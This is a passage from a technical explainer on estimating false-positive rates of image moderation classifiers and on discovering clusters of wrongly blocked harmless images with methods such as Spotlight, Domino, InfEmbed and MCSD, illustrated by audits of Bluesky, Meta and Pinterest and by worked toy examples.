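An audit that starts from labels can find a problem only in groups that someone has labelled. MSCOCO's annotators did not record age, so Leu and colleagues could not examine it there. The gender labels had only two values. Neither collection had labels for nappies, hands or close-up framing, and the team noticed these features only by looking through the flagged pictures afterwards. In the art audit, researchers noticed Serebriakova's paintings in a similar way, after they decided to sort the unanimous errors by artist.

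More labels help only up to a point, because the groups formed by combining them quickly become too small to test. Two genders, two skin tones and four age groups make 16 combinations. GCC has 223 pictures of seniors, and about one in nine of its pictures with a skin-tone label shows darker-skinned people. If the same share applies to seniors, there are about 24 pictures of darker-skinned seniors, before dividing them by gender. A classifier with an FPR of 2% would flag, on average, about half a picture out of those 24.

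In the same audit, the nudity filter CLIP-distance flagged 131 of the 11,685 control pictures (1.1%), although none of them contain people. That is almost as high as its rate on MSCOCO's photographs of people. The control pictures have no labels, so labels cannot show what the 131 have in common, and the audit does not report it.

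## How can a developer tell that a blocked image was harmless?

A false-positive rate (FPR) is calculated only over harmless images, so a developer must decide which images are harmless before measuring it. Most of the audits above assumed which images were harmless. A developer can also have people review blocked images, collect appeals from users, or use a stronger model to label the images. Each of these methods makes some clusters easy to find and others hard to find.

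### Collections assumed to be safe

The easiest approach is to treat every image in a collection as safe. Leu and colleagues did this with photographs, and *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* did it with nudes. The paper argues that typical artistic nudes differ from typical pornography, for example because they invite contemplation rather than arousal. It also acknowledges that any test based on such differences oversimplifies, and that some artists deliberately blur the line between art and pornography.

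A platform's policy may cover images that the art audit counts as harmless. The social network Bluesky labels posts, and a label can hide a post, put a warning in front of it or appear beside it. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) lists the official description of each label, and the one for "nudity" gives "artistic nudes" as its example. A classifier that puts this label on a painted nude is correct under Bluesky's policy, but the art audit would count the label as a false positive.

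Even a few harmful images in a collection assumed to be safe can distort the results. If 1% of the images break the policy and the classifier correctly flags them all, its apparent false positive rate will be at least 1%, even if it makes no mistakes. This makes low rates hard to interpret, such as the 1.2% that Leu and colleagues found for NSFW-CNN on pictures of women. Removing every image the classifier flags would not help, because it would remove the false positives too. The collection also contains only the kinds of image that somebody thought to collect.

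### Reviewing blocked images

Blocked images from real traffic include kinds that nobody thought to collect, and reviewers can judge them by the platform's own policy. On Facebook and Instagram, reviewers label a sample of the posts that Meta has acted against, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Two people may label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the resulting precision as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026.

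Such averages can hide large differences. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so spam affects the overall figure far more. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company therefore measures precision separately for each type of harm before adding up its mistakes. If a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next larger grouping. That is reasonable for estimating a total, but it would give a small cluster the error rate of the larger grouping instead of its own.

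Bluesky publishes its labels, so outsiders can check them. Singh and colleagues sampled 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 for each of nine labels. Two of the researchers judged whether each post was safe under Bluesky's policy, and a third broke ties. They judged 83.7% of the posts unsafe, with the share ranging from 100% for "porn" to 51% for "rude".

The 83.7% figure weights every label equally, although Bluesky applies some far more often than others. Weighting the results by how often each label appears in the study's data gives a precision of about 95%, mainly because 7.4 million of the 10.4 million labels are "porn". With this weighting, about two-thirds of the mistaken labels would be "sexual", which the researchers rejected in 16 of 111 cases. A developer looking for clusters in Bluesky's errors should probably start with images labeled "sexual".

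### The missing denominator

A developer cannot calculate an FPR from blocked images alone, because they don't include the harmless images that the classifier let through. In the earlier swimwear example, a reviewer who examined all the blocked images would find 5,000 harmless ones, of which 2,000 show swimwear. The reviewer would find the same numbers whether swimwear made up 1% or 40% of the million harmless images. At 1%, its FPR would be 2,000 / 10,000, or 20%. At 40%, its FPR would be 2,000 / 400,000, or 0.5%, which is the same as the average, so swimwear would not be a cluster.

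A random sample of all traffic supplies the missing number, because it shows what share of the traffic is harmless. Then

FPR = (1 − precision) × (share of traffic flagged) / (share of traffic that is harmless)

Singh and colleagues also judged 1,000 random Bluesky posts and found 973 of them safe. Bluesky labels about 1% of posts, so with a precision of 95% its FPR is roughly 0.05 × 1% / 97.3%, or 0.05%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) shows the same contrast between precision and FPR, since about one removal in ten was a mistake but these mistakes affected fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts.

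The random sample alone could not have produced the Bluesky estimate, because none of its 973 safe posts had a label. That result is consistent with any false positive rate from zero to 0.3%.

The two samples can also be combined to estimate the FPR for a single slice. In the swimwear example, a sample of 1,000 of the 14,500 blocked images would include about 138 harmless swimwear pictures, which implies about 2,000 among all blocked images. A random sample of 10,000 images from all traffic would include about 100 harmless swimwear pictures, which implies about 10,000 in all traffic. Dividing 2,000 by 10,000 gives the correct FPR of 20%, after reviewing only 11,000 images.

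Another option is to take one sample in which some images are more likely to appear than others. Pinterest does this every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Each item gets a weight

w = C × (s + ε)

where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models and ε is a small constant that gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of selection. An item's probability p of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The analysis then divides each sampled item's contribution by p, so an item that was ten times as likely to appear counts one-tenth as much.

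In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. A developer could use it to estimate an FPR. They would add up 1/p for the harmless images that the classifier flagged, then divide by the sum of 1/p for all harmless images in the sample. The same sample can be used for any slice whose members the developer can recognise, if the sample includes enough of them.

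The weights should not be too extreme. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising the risk score to the fourth power made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as it was with the unmodified score, because a few low-scoring items had a very large influence on the result.

### Appeals from users

People who know why they posted an image can point out mistakes that a reviewer would miss. Bluesky uses the label "sexual-figurative" for art with sexual themes, which it shows by default. Singh and colleagues cite a company report saying that moderators applied this label mainly when users appealed the automated system's misclassification of figurative art. Many of the labeled posts show anime or other fictional characters, often by artists who sell commissions. The appeals therefore helped reveal a group of images that the system repeatedly got wrong.

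Appeals are much less useful for measuring how common mistakes are. Bluesky (2026) reports that 267,509 people, under 1% of its users, appealed in 2025, and concludes that "most enforcement decisions stand without challenge". That does not show that the decisions were correct, since users may not notice a label or think it worth appealing. Singh and colleagues counted 206,724 reversed post labels. The weighted precision above implies about 490,000 mistaken ones, so fewer than half of the mistakes may have been reversed. This comparison is rough because the researchers and Bluesky's moderators may disagree about which labels were mistaken.

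Appeals also over-represent people who have a reason to complain and a place to do it. In the art audit, artists had sent their own removed works to the Don't Delete Art campaign. The number of works rose from 2 removed in 2016 to 31 in 2022, and the audit suggests that the campaign's growing visibility was one reason. Users of an image generator cannot judge whether a picture was harmless if the system blocks it before showing it to them.

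### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers may disagree about an image even after looking at it carefully. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. The raters' agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was low partly because the team favoured images on which earlier raters had split. In the Bluesky study, two researchers applying one written policy to labelled and random posts reached an agreement of 0.80 on a similar scale.

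The disagreement partly followed the raters' gender and ethnicity. If we pick one woman and one man from the raters, there is a 55% chance that the woman finds an image more harmful to herself than the man finds it to himself. If we pick one Black and one white rater, there is a 57% chance that the Black rater finds it more harmful. These differences are modest, but they can change whether a borderline image counts as harmless. In simulations with panels of five, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each tended to flag as biased 24 to 28 images that panels of all other raters considered safe. An audit that recruits a different panel can therefore get a different set of harmless images and a different FPR.

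Comments from the same raters, analysed in *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), help explain the disagreement. One image shows a sleeping man covered in red, and its prompt asks for red paint. Twenty-eight raters gave violence as a reason for considering it harmful, while four chose "not harmful". Some raters said that people who did not see the prompt would take the paint for blood. Whether this image is harmless therefore depends on whether its audience will see the prompt.

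Changes in reviewer training can also alter the results. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in the review process, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. A developer who compares FPRs from before and after such a change could mistake its effect for a change in the classifier.

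Keeping the individual votes on each image is more informative than keeping only the majority label, which hides how close the vote was. It is also more informative than keeping only images that everyone considers harmless, which removes contested groups such as artistic nudes, where clusters may be most likely. With the individual votes, a developer can calculate the FPR twice, once for images that everyone considers harmless and once for images that only a majority does. A cluster that appears in both calculations does not depend on how the developer treats close votes.

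### The same item under different rules

Some disagreements between reviewers disappear once they know which rule to apply. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this on text in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. One of their rules forbids harmful intent, and another forbids content that explains how to do harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" breaks the first rule but not the second, because it contains no instructions.

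In a similar case, Bluesky's automated system put the "self-harm" label on posts with an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which users had shared to protest against the erasure of slavery from history. The label is wrong because the man did not inflict the scars on himself, but a reviewer might still think the photograph needs a graphic content warning. Singh and colleagues' precision figures would not count this mistake if their annotators considered the posts unsafe for any reason, even one other than self-harm. To find clusters, it is better to ask whether an image broke the specific rule that the classifier applied.

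When a reviewer considers a blocked image harmless, there are three possible explanations:

- **The classifier misapplied the policy.** The self-harm label on the 1863 photograph is an example. The developer needs to fix the classifier.
- **The policy is too broad.** A nudity label on a painted nude is correct under Bluesky's rules, so anyone who objects to it should ask Bluesky to change the rules. Retraining the classifier to ignore the painting would make it less faithful to the policy.
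- **The reviewer's label is wrong.** The reviewer may have misread the policy or lacked information that the platform's moderators had.

Singh and colleagues ran into the last problem when they examined 50 of the posts that they had judged safe despite a Bluesky label. Many were replies, which the annotators had seen without the rest of the conversation, so they could not judge tone or intent. This may be why the annotators agreed with Bluesky on 91% of posts that started a conversation but only 72% of replies. Other posts contained ambiguous images, such as body art that resembled self-harm, film stills and pop album covers. These look more like classifier errors, although a broad rule against disturbing images could also cover a bloody film still. Singh and colleagues do not report how many posts were of each type.

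To tell the three explanations apart, a developer can show reviewers the policy and the full context, then ask separately whether the policy forbids the image and whether it should. If the policy does not forbid the image, the classifier was wrong. If the policy forbids it but reviewers think it should not, the policy may be too broad. If reviewers change their answer after seeing the context, their original label was probably wrong.

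### Labels from a stronger model

Reviewing thousands of images by hand is slow and expensive, so developers may want to use a model instead. At Pinterest, model labels cost about 95% less than human ones. Pinterest checks its labelling model against a "Golden Set" of examples labelled by policy experts (*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, 2026). It also sends a random selection of each day's items to human reviewers.

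These checks matter because a labelling model, like a classifier, can produce many false alarms when violations are rare. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports will be false. If a human-labelled sample shows the model's recall r and its own false-positive rate f, Dobi and colleagues can correct the result:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

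This correction assumes that the labelling model makes errors at about the same rate on all kinds of content. The correction fails if the model shares the safety classifier's bias. Suppose that, in the swimwear example, the labelling model mislabels 1,600 of the 2,000 wrongly blocked swimwear pictures as harmful and labels everything else correctly. The measured precision rises from 66% to 77%, so the classifier looks better than it is. The swimwear slice appears to have 400 false positives among 8,400 harmless pictures, and its measured FPR falls from 20% to under 5%. If the model labelled all 2,000 as harmful, the cluster would disappear.

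Models can inherit such biases from each other. According to the art audit, a Yahoo classifier labelled NudeNet's training images, so using Yahoo's OpenNSFW2 to check for NudeNet's mistakes would be questionable. Still, the two models don't necessarily make the same errors, since they flagged very different shares of the WikiArt nudes.

Rastogi and colleagues found that human experts and models can miss the same kinds of harmful images. They compared their 637 raters with trained policy reviewers and two guard models, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The reviewers and both models all missed many images that the raters considered biased or stereotyped. This isn't evidence that reviewers and models wrongly flag the same harmless images, but similar training could plausibly cause both kinds of error.

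A stronger model may also fail to follow the rule it is given. Zhang and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on texts where the rules on intent and instructions required different answers. The models answered correctly under both rules in only 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Newer models have replaced all four and may do better, but a developer should test a labelling model on the specific policy before relying on it.

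Blind review by several people can expose a shared bias. Zhang and colleagues used it to check reference labels they had derived from another model's scores. Five annotators labelled 200 texts without seeing the scores, the derived labels or the tested models' answers. The annotators' majority label matched the derived label in 82% of cases for a rule about offensive wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions.

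Reviewers should see blocked and accepted images mixed together, without knowing how either model classified them. Using several reviewers with different backgrounds makes it less likely that they all share the models' bias. The sample must include images that both models classify as harmful, because reviewing only the images on which the models disagree, though it would save many teams money, would miss every false alarm the models share. In the swimwear example, both models classify 11,100 images as harmful, and a random 500 of these would include about 72 harmless swimwear pictures, enough to give reviewers a good chance of noticing the pattern.

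## How does clustering by embedding find groups of errors?

Once a developer knows which harmless images a classifier blocked, an algorithm can search for clusters without labels for gender, clothing or style. Most of these algorithms use embeddings. The developer turns each image into an embedding, and the algorithm combines the embeddings with the classifier's decisions or scores to find regions where false positives are dense. A person then has to look at the images in each region, because the algorithm returns them without an explanation. This method works only if images that people would describe in the same way have embeddings that are close together.

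### Clustering only the false positives

The simplest version applies k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the false positives alone. The developer chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its images, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

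The resulting clusters reflect what the blocked images depict, which may have nothing to do with why the classifier blocked them. In the earlier swimwear example, suppose that a fifth of the million harmless images show dogs and that the classifier blocks these at the ordinary rate of 0.3%. The 5,000 false positives then include about 600 pictures of dogs, which could easily form the second-largest cluster, after swimwear, simply because people upload so many of them.

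Readers can follow each method by hand in a smaller example. It has twelve harmless images, placed in two dimensions instead of the hundreds that real embeddings have.

| Subject | Positions of blocked images | Positions of images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2) | (1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 1) |
| Swimwear | (7, 6), (8, 6), (7, 7) | (8, 7) |

When k-means is run on only the six blocked images with k = 2, it puts three dogs in one cluster and three pictures of swimwear in the other. The clusters are the same size, so they look equally serious. To compare their FPRs, the developer assigns each image that passed to the nearer of the two cluster centres, which are at about (2, 1.7) and (7.3, 6.3). Five of these images join the dogs and one joins the swimwear. The FPR is therefore 3/8, or 37.5%, for dogs and 3/4, or 75%, for swimwear.

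With real traffic, a random sample of the images that passed is enough. If the developer embeds a fraction r of them, then

FPR(cluster) = b / (b + a / r)

where b is the number of blocked images in the cluster and a is the number of sampled images that passed and lie nearest to its centre. With a sample of 1 in 100, the dog cluster in the larger example would have b = 606 and a of about 1,994, which gives 0.3%, compared with 20% for swimwear.

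In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic made a similar comparison for text. It used k-means to group a random sample of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. For each cluster, it compared the share of conversations that its safety classifiers flagged with an average "concern score" from 1 to 5, which a Claude model had assigned. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with a high flag rate but a low concern score were possible groups of false positives, and one of them consisted of conversations about choosing profile pictures and headshots.

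Anthropic also clustered only the flagged conversations and looked for groups with low concern scores. It found requests for help with résumés, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. This search is good for finding harmless subjects that get flagged, but not for measuring their FPRs.

Another option is to add the classifier's loss to each harmless image's embedding as one more number, then cluster all the harmless images together. The loss measures how wrong a score is. For a harmless image with score s, the usual loss is −ln(1 − s), which is close to 0 for a low score and rises steeply as s approaches 1. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Domino* that this often fails, probably because one extra number has little effect on distances that already depend on hundreds of others. Better methods give the errors a separate role in the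 calculation.

### Searching for the worst region

d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search directly for the region where a model does worst. Their method, Spotlight, gives each image a weight that depends on its distance from a movable centre μ:

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

Here xᵢ is the image's position and τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. An image at the centre has a weight of 1, and an image far away has a weight of 0. The algorithm then chooses μ and τ to

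maximise Σᵢ (kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ) ℓᵢ, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S

where ℓᵢ is the loss for image i. The first expression is the weighted average loss inside the spotlight. The minimum size S is essential, because without it the best spotlight would shrink to the single worst image.

On a set of harmless images, the developer can set ℓᵢ to 1 for a blocked image and 0 for one that passed. The weighted average loss is then a weighted FPR. With the usual loss, confident mistakes count for more. A harmless image with a score of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, while one with a score of 0.6 has a loss of 0.9.

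In the twelve-image example with S = 3, the best spotlight is centred on the blocked swimwear picture at (7, 6) and has τ = 0.25. The three blocked swimwear pictures get weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.75, the one that passed gets 0.5, and all the dogs get 0. The weighted FPR is 2.5 / 3, or 83%. This is higher than the true swimwear FPR of 75% because the algorithm raises the average by moving the spotlight away from the image that passed. A developer should therefore use the spotlight to find the group and then calculate its FPR separately.

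d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% for images because they found that spotlights covering 0.1% of a dataset were often hard to describe and those covering 10% included too many images with low losses. In the swimwear example, 2% of the harmless images is 20,000, only 10,000 of which show swimwear. Even if the spotlight included every swimwear image, the other half of its images would lower its FPR to about 10%.

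The search starts with a spotlight that covers the whole dataset and gradually shrinks it. To find a second group, the algorithm reduces the loss of each image according to its weight in the first spotlight and searches again:

ℓᵢ′ = (1 − kᵢ / maxⱼ kⱼ) ℓᵢ

d’Eon and colleagues tested this on a network that they had trained to predict gender from photographs of faces. The first five spotlights mainly showed faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black people in poor lighting, and Asian people. The algorithm had no labels for any of these features. The images with the highest individual losses, by contrast, were a mixture with no obvious theme.

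Their results on chest X-rays were less clear. They could recognise groups of X-rays with very high contrast or a letter "R" at the side, but they did not know enough radiology to judge whether the images in other groups shared a medical feature. Someone who inspects clusters of blocked paintings or medical photographs may have the same difficulty.

### Clustering positions and decisions together

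Spotlight finds one group at a time. Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, divides the whole dataset into clusters at once. In one of their examples, most of a bird classifier's training pictures of birds also show sky, so it reports birds in pictures of empty sky. Domino tries to put these misclassified pictures in one cluster, even if the dataset also contains many pictures of sky that the classifier judged correctly.

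Domino uses a mixture model, which assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden clusters and estimates what each cluster looks like. It chooses the clusters that maximise

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

For image i, zᵢ is the embedding, yᵢ is the true label and ŷᵢ is the classifier's decision. P(Sⱼ) is the share of images in cluster j. P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) is high if the image lies near the cluster's centre, and the other two terms are high if the image's label and the classifier's decision are typical of the cluster. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each cluster and updating the clusters to fit those estimates.

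The exponent γ sets the balance between the two aims of slice discovery. A higher γ favours clusters whose images have the same label and decision, which are more likely to contain many errors, over clusters of similar images, which are more likely to be coherent. *Domino* uses γ = 10 and recommends lowering it if the slices look incoherent and raising it if their error rates are too low. It fits 25 clusters and keeps those in which the labels and decisions differ most.

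The formula becomes simpler when every image is harmless. The true label yᵢ is then the same for all images, so the best estimate of P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) is 1 for every cluster. Since 1 to any power is 1, the term drops out. If ŷᵢ is 1 for a blocked image and 0 for one that passed, what remains is

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · [qⱼ^ŷᵢ · (1 − qⱼ)^(1 − ŷᵢ)]^γ

where qⱼ is the probability that the classifier blocks an image in cluster j. When the algorithm updates the clusters, it sets qⱼ to the blocked share of the cluster's images, which is the cluster's FPR. The difference between labels and decisions, which Domino uses to rank its clusters, becomes 2qⱼ. Domino therefore ranks clusters of harmless images by their FPR.

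A developer who has the scores can replace ŷᵢ with the score sᵢ. The model then clusters on position and score, and qⱼ becomes the cluster's average score. This accounts for images that narrowly passed, which a change of threshold might block. *CASPER* (2026) describes EDisa, a related method by Hua and colleagues that uses continuous values for the embedding, the error and the classifier's confidence. For a harmless image, the error is the score, so EDisa would also rely on little more than position and score.

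The twelve-image example shows what γ does. Suppose the two clusters are centred on the average positions of the dogs and the swimwear, with a variance of 1 in each direction. Based on its position and the cluster sizes alone, the blocked dog at (3, 2) is about 650 million times more likely to belong to the dog cluster. The decision to block it favours the swimwear cluster by a factor of 2, because q is 75% for that cluster and 37.5% for the dog cluster. The exponent turns this factor into 2^γ. At γ = 10 the factor is 1,024, so the dog stays in the dog cluster. At γ = 30 it is about a billion, so the dog is more likely to belong to the swimwear cluster.

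A high γ can therefore inflate a cluster's FPR by adding blocked images of other subjects and excluding similar images that passed. To measure the FPR fairly, a developer can assign a new set of harmless images to the clusters by position alone and count how many the classifier blocked in each cluster.

### Naming a slice from nearby text

Domino can also suggest a name for each slice, because CLIP places texts and images in the same space. It first averages the embeddings of the images in the slice. It then subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, so that the result describes what is unusual about these images within the class. Finally, it multiplies this difference by the embedding of each phrase on a long list and returns the phrase with the highest result:

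name = the phrase t that maximises (z̄_slice − z̄_class) · z_t

For one set of tests, Eyuboglu and colleagues made the list by putting each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the phrase "a photo of …". A set of only harmless images has just one class, so Domino would subtract the average of all harmless images. For a swimwear slice, the difference would point away from ordinary pictures and, ideally, towards words such as "bikini" or "beach".

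Domino can only return phrases from the list. In the team's tests, its first choice was the right name or a synonym in roughly 35% to 41% of cases. Even a correct name describes the whole slice and may not describe the cause of the errors. If the classifier blocked swimwear only when the person was lying down, Domino might still return "beach". A developer could look for a more specific name by subtracting the average embedding of the swimwear pictures that passed instead of the average for all harmless images.

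### Grouping errors by the training examples behind them

Two images can look alike but be blocked for different reasons. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a coherent slice as a group of images whose errors have the same cause in the training data. Its method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image would change if the developer removed one training image and retrained the model.

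In principle, each test image has a list of influences with one entry for every training image. That list is too long to cluster, so InfEmbed compresses it into an influence embedding, which had 100 numbers in most of the team's experiments. The dot product of a training image's embedding and a test image's embedding approximates the training image's influence on the test image. InfEmbed then applies ordinary k-means to the test images' embeddings.

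Wang and colleagues show what this measures in a simple case, in which they consider only the last layer of the network. Two images tend to join the same cluster if

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

is large. Here x is the image's representation in the last layer, y is its true label and p is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes. The dashes mark the values for the second image. For a harmless image with score s, y is (1, 0) and p is (1 − s, s), so y − p is (s, −s). For two harmless images with scores s and s′, the expression becomes

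2 × s × s′ × (x · x′)

Two similar images with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 have a first factor of 1.44. If the second score is 0.01 instead, the factor falls to 0.018. InfEmbed therefore tends to group harmless images that the classifier represents similarly and scores highly. Like Domino on a harmless-only set, it combines position and score, but the developer doesn't have to choose a γ.

InfEmbed can also identify the training images that contributed most to a slice's errors, which Wang and colleagues call the slice's opponents. One slice from a network trained on ImageNet contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. Its strongest opponents all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. In another test, the team added a tag, a stripe or a blur to all the training X-rays of one age group. The resulting model made many mistakes on X-rays from that age group that lacked the mark. InfEmbed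 found these mistakes, and about 80% of the slice's opponents were training X-rays with the mark.

For a cluster of blocked swimwear images, the opponents might be explicit photographs taken on beaches, which would suggest adding harmless beach photographs to the training set. They might also be ordinary swimwear pictures mislabelled as explicit, which would suggest correcting the labels. A person still has to work out which feature of the opponents matters. The method also requires the training data and access to the network's internals, so an outside auditor usually cannot use it. Domino needs only the images, their labels and the classifier's decisions.

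### Following neighbours instead of distances

Spotlight searches for a round region and Domino's clusters are round or oval, but a real group may have a more complicated shape. For example, swimwear pictures could range from plain catalogue photographs to crowded beaches, and each picture might closely resemble a few others while the two extremes lie far apart.

Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, deal with this by linking each image to its nearest neighbours. Their method, MCSD, sets qᵢⱼ to 1 if image j is among the ten nearest neighbours of image i and to 0 otherwise. (This q is unrelated to the one in Domino.) It then gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights to

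maximise Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

The first sum increases with the losses of the images in the slice. The second increases with the number of links between those images, and λ sets its weight. The last condition limits the slice to a fraction α of the n images. Yu and colleagues measure a slice's coherence by its "manifold compactness", the average number of links per image that stay inside the slice.

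Suppose each image in the twelve-image example is linked to its three nearest neighbours, the slice can hold four images, λ is 1, and the loss is 1 for a blocked image and 0 for one that passed. The four swimwear pictures have a total loss of 3 and 12 links among themselves, so they score 15, which is higher than any group of four dogs scores. Without the picture that passed, the loss would still be 3, but only 6 links would remain and the score would be 9. MCSD therefore keeps that picture, and the slice has the correct FPR of 75%.

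Yu and colleagues ran MCSD separately on each true class, and two of the tests closely resemble a search for false-positive clusters. In one, a model classified 9.0% of chest X-rays from healthy patients as showing illness. In the slice MCSD found, the rate was 36.7%, and the sampled X-rays all showed the chest from the left side. In the other test, a model flagged 9.1% of non-toxic online comments as toxic, compared with 39.2% in the slice. The X-ray result is more useful to a developer because it includes a shared feature that a person can name and check.

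The size limit matters here too. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), the preprint of the same paper, reports a test in its appendix in which a model recognised blond hair in 76.4% of photographs of blond people. The model's accuracy in the slice was 19.2% when the slice was limited to 1% of these photographs, 33.8% at 5%, and 67.7% at 30%. The team chose the limit from experience, and a developer will probably need to try several. This is practical because the slowest run on this face dataset took under three minutes for 16,811 images, although Domino took only 26 seconds.

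### Features that the embedding does not separate

All the methods that search by position depend on the embedding to place the affected images near each other. Suppose the classifier in the swimwear example had the same problem with red clothes instead, at the same rates. If the embedding arranges images only by subject and setting, each region contains about 1% red clothes, so every region has the same FPR as the whole dataset, 0.5%. Spotlight, Domino and MCSD could not find the problem in this embedding.

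A feature can also be present in an embedding but affect distances too little for clustering to find it. For example, if an embedding has 128 independent directions, each with a variance of 1, the average squared distance between two images is 256. If people with lighter and darker skin differ on average by 2 units in one direction and not at all in the others, the average squared distance between a person from one group and a person from the other is 260. This difference would hardly affect the clusters, but a classifier that used only the relevant direction could still identify the group correctly 84% of the time.

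Embeddings from medical models seem to contain information about patients that a plot doesn't show. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) plotted the embeddings of several CLIP-like models and saw no separation by patients' sensitive attributes. The researchers then trained small classifiers on the same embeddings and concluded that the embeddings did contain information about these attributes. A plot or a clustering that shows no group is therefore weak evidence that the classifier treats all groups alike.

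For photographs, the evidence on skin tone is limited but somewhat more encouraging. Of the five spotlights on the gender classifier, one mainly showed Black people in poor lighting and another mainly showed Asian people, so features related to ethnicity can affect distances enough to form a group. But those photographs were close-ups of faces. In a picture of a whole person on a street, skin takes up much less of the image and may affect the embedding less.

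Colour can have a large effect on CLIP. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), a version of CLIP recognised 81% of fruit in ordinary pictures but only 51% when the colours were changed. The embedding of a yellow aubergine, for example, moved towards those of other yellow things such as lemons. An embedding this sensitive to the colour of a fruit could plausibly separate pictures dominated by a red dress, but it is much less certain to separate pictures in which a red shirt is a small detail.

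Domino might fail to name the colour of black, white or grey clothes. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP usually names colours correctly but rarely uses "white", "gray" or "black" as colour labels. If Domino found a group of people in black clothes, a developer who looked only at the suggested names could miss the colour.

Stable Diffusion's filter and LAION's classifier receive only an image's CLIP embedding, so they cannot respond to a feature that is missing from it. An audit with the same version of CLIP therefore has access to all the information they use. Clustering could still miss some of the errors made by LAION's classifier, which may give great weight to a direction that has little effect on the distances between embeddings.

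The larger risk is that Domino's name for a slice could repeat the filter's mistake. Stable Diffusion's filter blocks an image because it lies near a forbidden concept in CLIP's space, and Domino names a slice by finding nearby text in that same space. For the donuts and bananas that the filter flagged, Domino might return a sexual term, and a developer could conclude that the filter was right. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a test with a model that predicted people's sex from photographs. For a slice of women whom the model had misclassified as men, Domino's naming step gave "man" as an explanation.

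Using a different embedding for the audit reduces this risk. One option is the classifier's own last layer, which probably represents the features the classifier relies on. When Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on trained image classifiers, CLIP's embeddings worked better overall than the classifiers' own, by nearly 15 percentage points on their main measure. But the gap was much smaller for errors that came from a misleading correlation in the training data. This gives some support for using the last layer, because such correlations are also a likely cause of false-positive clusters.

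A search that uses the classifier's last layer can also miss errors. d'Eon and colleagues warn that a model's biased representation may hide an important one. For example, if a nudity classifier represents medical and explicit photographs in almost the same way, its last layer will not separate medical photographs from other pictures with bare skin, though CLIP might do so easily. A developer with the resources should therefore run the search at least twice, once with the classifier's own embedding and once with an embedding from an unrelated model.

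People can also supply information that distances do not. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the errors of a toxicity classifier for text. An algorithm selects errors that may belong to the same slice, an annotator confirms which do, and the algorithm uses the answers to choose the next errors. On several slices, the best versions achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels for slice membership. Because the algorithm learns from the answers which parts of the embedding matter, it could in principle group errors by a feature such as skin tone even if that feature has little effect on overall distances, but the annotator would first have to notice that some of the errors share it.

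## How can a model or an annotator put a name to the group?

Clustering returns a group of images without an explanation, and people who look at the same group often explain it differently. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs in which an object detector had made many mistakes. Three students described each set. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the 40 sets that came from Domino and a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot.

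Other methods start with a list of features that a person can name, such as "swimwear" or "a hospital room", then find the images that have each feature and compare error rates. Every group they return already has a name, although the name can be wrong.

### From captions to error rates
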